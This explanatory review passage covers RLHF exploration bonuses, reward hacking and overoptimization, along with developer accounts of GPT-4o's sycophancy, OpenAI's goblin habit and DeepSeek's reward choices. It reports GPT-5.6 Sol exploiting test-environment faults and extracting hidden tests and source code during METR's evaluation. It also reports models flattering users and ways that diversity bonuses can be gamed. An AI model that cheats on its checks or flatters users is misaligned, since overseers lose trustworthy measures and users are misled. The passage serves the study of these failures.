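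p(Y beats Y′) − ½ + ε

where p is the reward model's prediction. A positive signal makes Y more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The small positive constant ε is what Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge.

Each pair enters the update in both orders. If p is 0.7 and ε is zero, the better response gets 0.2 and the worse one −0.2. With an ε of 0.05, chosen here for illustration, they get 0.25 and −0.15, so the upward push is larger than the downward one.

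Without the nudge, online training improved the policy for a while, and then performance collapsed. Going back to an earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave worse results than the nudge. The labeller's errors can't explain the collapse, because the same simulator labelled the responses and evaluated the policy. The problem must have been in the reward model's estimates or in the policy updates, even though new labels kept arriving.

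Asghari and colleagues don't say why the nudge helps, but the reason may be how they sample responses. The nudge adds a constant to every signal, which would make no difference on average if responses came from the policy's full distribution. But their method samples each token from only the five most probable ones, so for randomly sampled responses, the nudge raises the combined probability of those five on average. This could stop probability from shifting to unlikely tokens each time an update lowers a response's probability. If so, the nudge restrains the policy rather than helping it explore.

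The update also includes a KL penalty, measured against a moving average of the policy's own recent weights. The penalty slows changes to the policy but doesn't tie it to the original model, so the policy can move far from that model over a long run. The reward model then depends on new labels to stay accurate.

#### What they measured and what they projected

The baseline was offline RLHF, which used labels only on the original model's responses. It needed more than 200,000 labels to match what information-directed exploration achieved with 20,000, a measured gain in label efficiency of more than ten times.

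The tenfold gain is for the whole system and doesn't separate the effect of online learning from that of uncertainty-guided exploration. The new algorithm differs from offline RLHF in collecting labels on the current policy's responses, in using the nudge, and in how it chooses pairs. Comparing it with the group's own online RLHF isolates exploration, because that algorithm also has the nudge but sends the labeller a random two of the 16 responses. Asghari and colleagues report large gains from both online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration.

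The better-known figure of 1,000 times is a projection. They fitted a curve to the win rate w of each method after n labels,

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

with a separate a and b for each method, and extended both curves. With a million labels, information-directed exploration would match offline RLHF with a billion.

A billion labels is 5,000 times as many as offline RLHF had in the experiment, and a million is five times the number of training prompts. The projected gain also depends on how much the exponent b differs between the exploring method and offline RLHF, so a small error in either exponent would change it a great deal. For the gain to rise from about 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the exploring method.

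The form of the curve is a bigger problem for judging robustness, because it can only rise towards a win rate of 100% and so cannot represent overoptimization. Gao and colleagues' curves for the gold score do show this, rising and then falling. The tenfold gain seems solid for this setup, but the thousandfold gain is best treated as a guess that assumes nothing new goes wrong.

Asghari and colleagues leave the choice of prompts to future work. Mehta and colleagues (2023) had already studied this in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Active Exploration*, where the algorithm also chooses which prompts to request labels for. Choosing prompts could save more labels, because the reward model already predicts every comparison well on some prompts.

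### When the labeller is also the judge

In both studies, the simulator that labelled the explored responses also evaluated the trained policy. This is a reasonable way to measure how quickly an algorithm learns a given labeller's preferences, but it cannot show whether the algorithm avoided the labeller's errors, because any response the simulator overrates counts as a success.

Suppose passive exploration raises the true reward by 1 point and doesn't exploit any of the labeller's errors. An active method raises the true reward by only 0.6 points, but it finds responses that the labeller overrates by 0.9 on average. By the labeller's score, the active method gains 1.5 points and passive exploration gains 1. The scores would be the same if the active method had raised the true reward by 1.5 points without exploiting any errors.

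A second judge helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the labeller's. The active method still wins by 1.05 to 1 if the judge shares half of the labeller's overrating, but loses by 0.6 to 1 if it shares none. A reward model trained on the same comparisons as the labeller is likely to share many of its errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues found when T5-XXL rated their policies more favourably than PaLM 2 did.

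Asghari and colleagues argue that their results are likely to carry over to people because the simulator is much larger than the policy, so its choices are more complex than the policy or its reward model can represent. The simulator's size makes the learning problem harder and more realistic, but it doesn't show that the simulator chooses as people do, since a complex labeller can still consistently favour long or confident answers.

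The paper gives one example that a reader can check without the simulator. If a person had walked at 14 km/h instead of 10, they would have covered 20 km more in the same time, and the task is to find how far they actually walked. The offline policy's answer was about 33 km, while the exploring policy's was 50 km, which is correct. The example was chosen to illustrate the method, so it doesn't measure the policies' accuracy.

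Other experiments, including the tests of the exploration bonuses XPO, SELM and the General Exploratory Bonus, used judges that had not labelled the explored responses. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used neither a human nor a learned labeller, because they trained models on mathematics problems with known answers.

| Study | What it explored | Labeller | Judge | Are they related? |
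|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Pairs chosen from 100 responses | Reward model built on Gemini Pro | The same reward model | Identical |
| Asghari and colleagues | Pairs chosen from 16 responses | Reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | The same reward model | Identical |
| Xie and colleagues (XPO) | Responses that are rare under the reference policy | Preference model, 8 billion parameters | GPT-4 models on chat benchmarks; known answers | Different models |
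| Zhang and colleagues (SELM) | Responses with a high optimistic reward | PairRM, 0.4 billion parameters | GPT-4 models on chat benchmarks; known answers | Different models, but some shared data |
| Li and colleagues, preferences | Responses that are rare under the reference policy | Reward model, 8 billion parameters | Reward scores; GPT-4; known answers | GPT-4 and the known answers are separate from the labeller |
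| Li and colleagues, mathematics | Rare correct solutions | Program that checks answers | Known answers to other problems | Same kind of check |
| Hu and colleagues | Varied solutions to the same problem | Program that checks answers | Known answers to other problems | Same kind of check |

SELM's shared data come from UltraFeedback, its training set, whose original ratings came from GPT-4. The GPT-4 judge is therefore not a complete outsider.

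### Exploration bonuses under other judges

All three methods add a bonus to iterative DPO, a version of online DPO that collects preference data in large batches. Without the bonus, each method explores only passively, so comparing it with iterative DPO isolates the effect of the bonus better than comparing it with offline RLHF.

In AlpacaEval 2, a GPT-4 model compares each response with a fixed reference response, and the length-controlled score corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Arena-Hard uses a similar comparison on harder prompts, and MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10. The table gives the results after three rounds of training.

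| Method and starting model | Benchmark | Passive | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on demonstrations | AlpacaEval 2 | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| | Arena-Hard | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| | GSM8K | 72.9% | 76.0% |
| SELM, Zephyr-7B fine-tuned on demonstrations | AlpacaEval 2 | 22.2% | 24.3% |
| | MT-Bench | 7.46 | 7.61 |
| SELM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 33.2% | 34.7% |
| | MT-Bench | 8.18 | 8.25 |
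| General Exploratory Bonus, Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on demonstrations | AlpacaEval 2 | 25.7% | 24.9–28.3% |
| | MATH-500 | 67.6% | 68.4–71.0% |

The ranges for the General Exploratory Bonus cover its three variants.

The bonuses help slightly in nearly every row. Xie and colleagues warn that rerunning with another random seed can change win rates on the chat benchmarks by 3 to 4 points, which is more than XPO's gain on either. After the first round, XPO was slightly behind passive exploration on both. These results are encouraging, but one run per method is too few to establish a two-point difference.

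On GSM8K, the starting model scored 73.5%, and one round of passive training raised this to 77.8%, higher than XPO's final score. Two more passive rounds lowered it to 72.9%, so XPO's advantage over passive training comes mostly from losing less of the early improvement.

Xie and colleagues also tested a model from another group that had trained with the same prompts and labeller but generated eight responses to each prompt, four times as many as XPO, and compared the best with the worst. It beat XPO on AlpacaEval 2, with 31.7%, but did worse on Arena-Hard, with 23.1. Generating more responses and picking the extremes is a simple alternative to a bonus, at least when generating responses takes little compute.

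SELM's reported gains of 16.2 and 11.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 are relative to the starting models. Iterative DPO without the bonus achieves most of that improvement, and the bonus adds 2.1 and 1.5 points. The comparison is fair because Zhang and colleagues tuned the settings for DPO first and then used the same ones for SELM.

They also varied the strength of the optimism, α. A very small α gave nearly the same results as passive exploration, and a large one made training less effective on AlpacaEval 2. Yet the policy's responses tended to get higher scores from PairRM, the labeller, as α increased. This illustrates why the labeller is a poor judge of the policy, since a developer who looked only at PairRM's scores might have kept increasing α.

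Li and colleagues reran the older bonuses in their own setup. On held-out prompts from UltraFeedback, they measured how often each policy beat its starting model. With a KL penalty, the win rates were:

| Bonus | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (passive) | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| General Exploratory Bonus | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

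SELM and XPO use essentially the same bonus, but each beats passive exploration with one model and does worse with the other. This suggests that differences of about a point are mostly noise or depend on implementation details. Only the General Exploratory Bonus is ahead with both models, and Li and colleagues designed it.

On Llama, the variant with the highest win rate on these prompts (75.0%) had the lowest result on AlpacaEval 2 (24.9%, below passive exploration), while the variant with the lowest win rate (74.3%) had the highest AlpacaEval 2 result (28.3%). This reversal deserves little weight, because the win rates differ by less than a point and the average rewards on the same prompts rank the three variants in the same order as AlpacaEval 2. Still, it shows that the choice of score can determine which method looks best.

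#### A labeller that checks answers

The clearest gains came from a mathematics experiment with a much more reliable labeller, a program that checked final answers. Li and colleagues started with 17,000 problems and removed about 5,000 that the model Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts. Correct solutions to the remaining 12,000 were rare, which is when theory predicts exploration should help. Each training pair had one correct and one wrong solution.

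Pass@16 is the share of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts was correct. On OlympiadBench, it rose from 57.8% under plain DPO to between 64.6% and 65.8%. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, it rose from 23.2% to between 28.2% and 29.5%, and on MATH-500 it rose from 89.8% to about 93%.

These gains are larger than those in the preference experiments, and a policy can't get them by exploiting a judge's bias. That fits the view that exploration works best when labels are reliable on unusual responses. However, the experiment changed the model, the task and the measure as well as the labeller, so it doesn't isolate the labeller's effect. Pass@16 also favours variety, because 16 different attempts are more likely to include a correct one than 16 similar ones. A user who gets one answer might not see the same improvement.

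A cleaner test would train the same model on the same prompts using each of several labellers of known reliability, with and without the exploration bonus, and have one independent judge score all the policies. If the theory is right, the bonus should help most with the most reliable labeller and could do harm with the least reliable one.

### Gaming the bonus

A policy can exploit an exploration bonus as it can any other reward. XPO and SELM reward the policy for making the reference policy's responses less probable. Because the bonus is logarithmic, halving a response's probability adds the same amount to the bonus however improbable the response already is. The freed probability could go to a better response or to nonsense. Only the preference loss distinguishes the two, to the extent that the preference labels cover them.

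Li and colleagues apply their bonus only to rejected responses, so that it doesn't lower the probability of preferred ones. This restriction prevents some damage, but the labeller still decides which responses count as rejected. They found that the bonus worked well when it was between a millionth and a hundredth of the main training loss. Larger bonuses interfered with learning, and smaller ones gave the same results as no bonus.

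Hu and colleagues' method, DIVER, rewards variety directly. The model writes a group of solutions to each mathematics problem, and each solution gets a bonus for differing from the others. DIVER measures this difference in two ways. Textual diversity is higher when a solution shares fewer word sequences with the others, and equational diversity is the share of a solution's formulas that appear in no other solution.

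Both diversity measures are easy to exploit. A page of random characters shares almost no word sequences with a real solution, so its textual diversity would be nearly the maximum. A solution whose only formula is meaningless would have an equational diversity of 1. Hu and colleagues therefore give the bonus only to solutions with the correct final answer.

Restricting the bonus to correct solutions matters more than the bonus's size might suggest, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation when it calculates advantages. Suppose all four solutions in a group are wrong, so each has a reward of zero. Three have a diversity of 0.2, and the fourth, which is gibberish, has a diversity of 1. If wrong solutions could earn a bonus of 0.01 times their diversity, the rewards would be 0.002, 0.002, 0.002 and 0.01, and the gibberish would get an advantage of 1.73. A bonus 100 times larger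 would give the same advantage. On problems that the model can't yet solve, any such bonus would therefore train it to produce strange solutions. With the correctness condition, all four rewards stay at zero, and the group has no effect.

The condition doesn't prevent a correct solution from receiving an undeserved bonus. If a solution uses three formulas that also appear in the others, its equational diversity is zero. Adding seven irrelevant formulas raises this to 0.7 without changing the final answer. When every solution in a group is correct, their rewards differ only by the bonus, and the same division by the standard deviation turns that difference into a strong incentive for padding.

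Hu and colleagues add the bonus through potential-based shaping, which rewards each new token for the change in diversity it causes. They prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged. By their calculation, the changes add up to the diversity of the finished solution, apart from a discount factor. Two correct solutions can therefore still receive different total rewards. For tasks that end, the usual guarantee requires the potential to have the same value at every end point, but diversity varies between finished solutions. The theorem is therefore weaker protection against gaming than the correctness condition.

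DIVER improved results on problems with known answers. On AIME 2025, it raised the share of problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts by 6.7 points. On benchmarks outside mathematics, it beat GRPO without the bonus by 3.2 points. In a preliminary experiment, Hu and colleagues trained one model on the more varied groups of solutions and another on the less varied ones. The first scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics and 2.6 points higher on other subjects, so variety seems useful in itself.

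The correctness condition depends on a check that padding and strange wording can't influence. When a user asks for advice or a story, a learned reward would have to determine which responses are good enough to earn the bonus. A response that the reward model overrates would then receive both a high reward and the bonus for being unusual.

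## Learned rewards in production training

Developers of commercial chatbots combine many rewards in one training run and decide whether to release the model based partly on users' reactions. The main evidence about how learned rewards behave at this scale comes from the developers' own accounts, which omit much of what a controlled experiment would report.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

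On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains these models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and popularity with users. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Other changes aimed to make better use of memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the user ratings had probably added to the problem, because they can favour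 agreeable answers.

OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward puts a frank answer one point ahead of a flattering one, and two separate changes each give the flattering answer 0.6 points. The frank answer still leads by 0.4 with either change alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 with both. If the reference policy gives the two answers equal probability and β = 0.1, adding the second change takes the frank answer from about 55 times as likely as the flattering one to about one-seventh as likely. Testing each change separately would not reveal this reversal.

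The combined model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the pre-launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive reactions from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

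The user trials measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. The same kind of feedback therefore helped train and evaluate the model, much as some of the exploration experiments used one simulator for both. The offline evaluations didn't have this problem, but they didn't measure the quality that got worse.

An ensemble trained on the ratings would probably not have helped. Users do tend to approve of agreeable answers, and all its members would have predicted this. The mistake was to treat approval as a sign of quality. Disagreement between the ratings reward and the main reward might have been a better warning, but OpenAI doesn't report testing this.

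In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Most of the remedies in the longer account concern evaluation, including tests for sycophancy, an optional early trial for users, and a commitment to block a launch over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

### How a reward for nerdiness spread goblins

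OpenAI's models started putting goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, a mostly harmless problem that *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces to a particular reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%.

The habit was most common among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as other ChatGPT responses. OpenAI then compared outputs generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for outputs with either word.

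This is more specific evidence than OpenAI gave for GPT-4o, because it compares responses to the same task under a single reward. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the cause, since responses with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward came from a trained reward model or from a language model applying written criteria.

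Training applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Some outputs from reinforcement learning went into later fine-tuning data, and OpenAI suggests that this helped spread the habit by making the model more likely to produce the same words again. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the habit. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with the Nerdy setting.

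Reusing outputs in this way can also weaken penalties for moving away from the reference policy. Suppose a habit appears in one in 1,000 responses under the reference policy. A new policy that always has the habit, and is otherwise unchanged, has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the reference. If developers then fine-tune the next reference policy on outputs that include the habit, and its frequency rises to one in ten, the divergence for the same behaviour falls to 2.3 nats, even though nobody has decided that the habit is good.

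### Why DeepSeek limited its learned rewards

The Chinese developer DeepSeek avoided learned rewards when it trained its models to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek had observed neural reward models to be vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes a lot of compute and complicates the process. These drawbacks of retraining matter because fresh labels and a retrained reward model were among the more effective remedies in the simulated experiments.

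DeepSeek-R1-Zero's first reward came from a program that checked its final answers to mathematics problems and ran its code against tests. A second reward, with equal weight, was for putting its reasoning between the required tags. At each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million responses. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

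DeepSeek wanted the model to find ways of reasoning that people might not have shown it, so it skipped the usual fine-tuning on demonstrations. It also constrained the policy only weakly, using a KL coefficient of 0.001 and replacing the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps. At that coefficient, a reward error of 0.01 distorts the optimal policy as much as an error of 1 does at a coefficient of 0.1. This comparison is rough because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, but a learned reward would need to be extremely accurate to be safe under such a weak constraint.

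The released model, DeepSeek-R1, also had to handle writing and other tasks that a program can't check. DeepSeek trained two reward models for these:

- The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 comparisons labelled by DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference in average score. It also made sure that preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths across the dataset.
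- The safety model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, each marked as safe or unsafe.

Repeated judgements reduce noise and order effects, but they don't remove a consistent bias in DeepSeek-V3's preferences. Balancing the lengths removes an obvious shortcut but can leave others, such as the overuse of lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

DeepSeek used the learned rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. A plot in *DeepSeek-R1* shows the helpfulness reward rising while performance on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls. This suggests overoptimization in a large production model, but the plot doesn't directly measure whether people found the answers less helpful.

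The version with 400 steps did not have the same decline. During the final stage, the model's Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029, its AlpacaEval 2 score from 62.1% to 87.6%, and its Arena-Hard score from 75.6 to 92.3. The learned rewards may have contributed to the higher chat scores, but this stage also included program-checked rewards, and a GPT-4 model judged both chat benchmarks. The results don't show how much each reward contributed or whether 400 steps was the best choice.

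DeepSeek treats this as a temporary solution. For tasks without a reliable reward, it relied on supervised data from human annotators and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. It hoped that a robust reward model would eventually allow more reinforcement learning on these tasks.

### Model judges, written criteria and ensembles

DeepSeek also used a language model as a judge in a more restricted way. When it collected reasoning examples for fine-tuning, it gave DeepSeek-V3 the correct answer to some problems and asked whether the new model's answer matched. This is usually easier than judging an answer without a reference, and style is less likely to affect the result.

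DeepSeek's 2026 model, V4, reportedly relies more on such judges. According to Kili Technology, a company that sells training-data services, V4 uses a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify, replacing reward models that output only a number. It needs less human annotation but still requires evaluation data guided by rubrics, which are written scoring criteria. The writer of a rubric can instruct the judge to ignore length or flattery, but only if they have thought of the problem. Raychev and colleagues' experiments with judges that reason before answering are also a reason for caution, because the more accurate judges often produced worse policies.

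Developers must also decide which parts of a response to reward. DeepSeek's helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, while its safety model scored the reasoning too. OpenAI has avoided training against its models' reasoning, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. This is meant to reduce the pressure on a model to conceal its intentions. If a reward penalises reasoning that mentions a shortcut, a policy can raise its score either by not taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it.

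OpenAI doesn't mention an ensemble penalty in its accounts of these failures, and neither does DeepSeek in its description of R1's rewards. DeepSeek describes one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, while OpenAI says little about how it calculates its rewards. Leading developers may still use ensembles, since these are only a few documents from two companies. A company whose ensemble had prevented one problem would have no reason to mention it in an account of a different failure.

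The accounts show that rewards can go wrong in large training runs by experienced teams, which experiments with small models couldn't establish. They are much weaker evidence about remedies. To find out what an ensemble would have changed, OpenAI would have to repeat the GPT-4o update with and without one, keep everything else the same, and have people who did not provide the training labels compare the results. A similar set of runs, each leaving out one of the update's changes, could show whether the thumbs-up reward was necessary for the failure.

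### Do program-checked rewards solve the problem?

R1-Zero's success suggests avoiding learned rewards wherever a program can check the answer. This is good advice for many mathematics and programming tasks, since confident prose or a neatly formatted list won't raise the program's score. But that score can still differ from the true reward.

Wang and colleagues point out that such rewards are usually based only on the outcome, not on how the model reached it. A sound derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning get the same score, so training does not directly favor the derivation.

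Suppose a question has four possible answers and the model can't solve it. Of 16 responses, four guess correctly, 11 guess wrongly and one admits that it doesn't know. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, GRPO gives each correct guess an advantage of 1.73 and every other response −0.58. The 15 guesses therefore average about 0.04, while the admission gets −0.58. Training thus discourages the model from admitting that it doesn't know, even though the grading program marked every answer correctly.

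Checking programs also make ordinary mistakes. An exact text comparison may reject 0.5 when the expected answer is 1/2, and weak software tests may accept a program that works only on the tested inputs. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* examines rule-based and model-based checkers in mathematical reasoning and reports limitations and vulnerabilities. It also notes that researchers know little about how reliable these checkers are or how they affect reinforcement learning.

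Program-checked rewards therefore need robustness too, especially against a policy that has learned to look for the tests.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the hidden tests

METR found this kind of behaviour in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. In some attempts, the model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task didn't allow, both of which METR counts as cheating. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software.

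In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
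| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three use the same attempts by the same model. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measure of the model's ability. METR usually counts cheating as failure. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

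This result comes from an evaluation, not a measurement of training, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol learned to cheat because a program had rewarded it for passing tests. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. The result does show that a capable model can find faults in automatic scoring that the task developers missed or failed to fix.

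If developers used similar tasks for training and the scoring program accepted these exploits, reinforcement learning would make them more common. An exploration method could find them sooner. A program that checks only the outcome cannot distinguish a solution copied from hidden source code from a rare correct solution, so the copied solution could earn an exploration bonus as well as the full reward.

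Developers can search for cheating and give it a reward of zero, as METR does when it counts cheating as failure. The cheating detector then becomes part of the reward, so it has to stay accurate as the policy changes. If it catches 90% of exploits, training discourages those and still rewards the other 10%. The share it catches may then fall because the remaining exploits are harder to recognise.

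METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was fairly easy to see and that OpenAI had caught and reported incidents. If later models showed much less bad behaviour, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. It thinks a test shortly before release can't rule this out, and that evaluators would need much deeper access to the developer's internal systems to do so.
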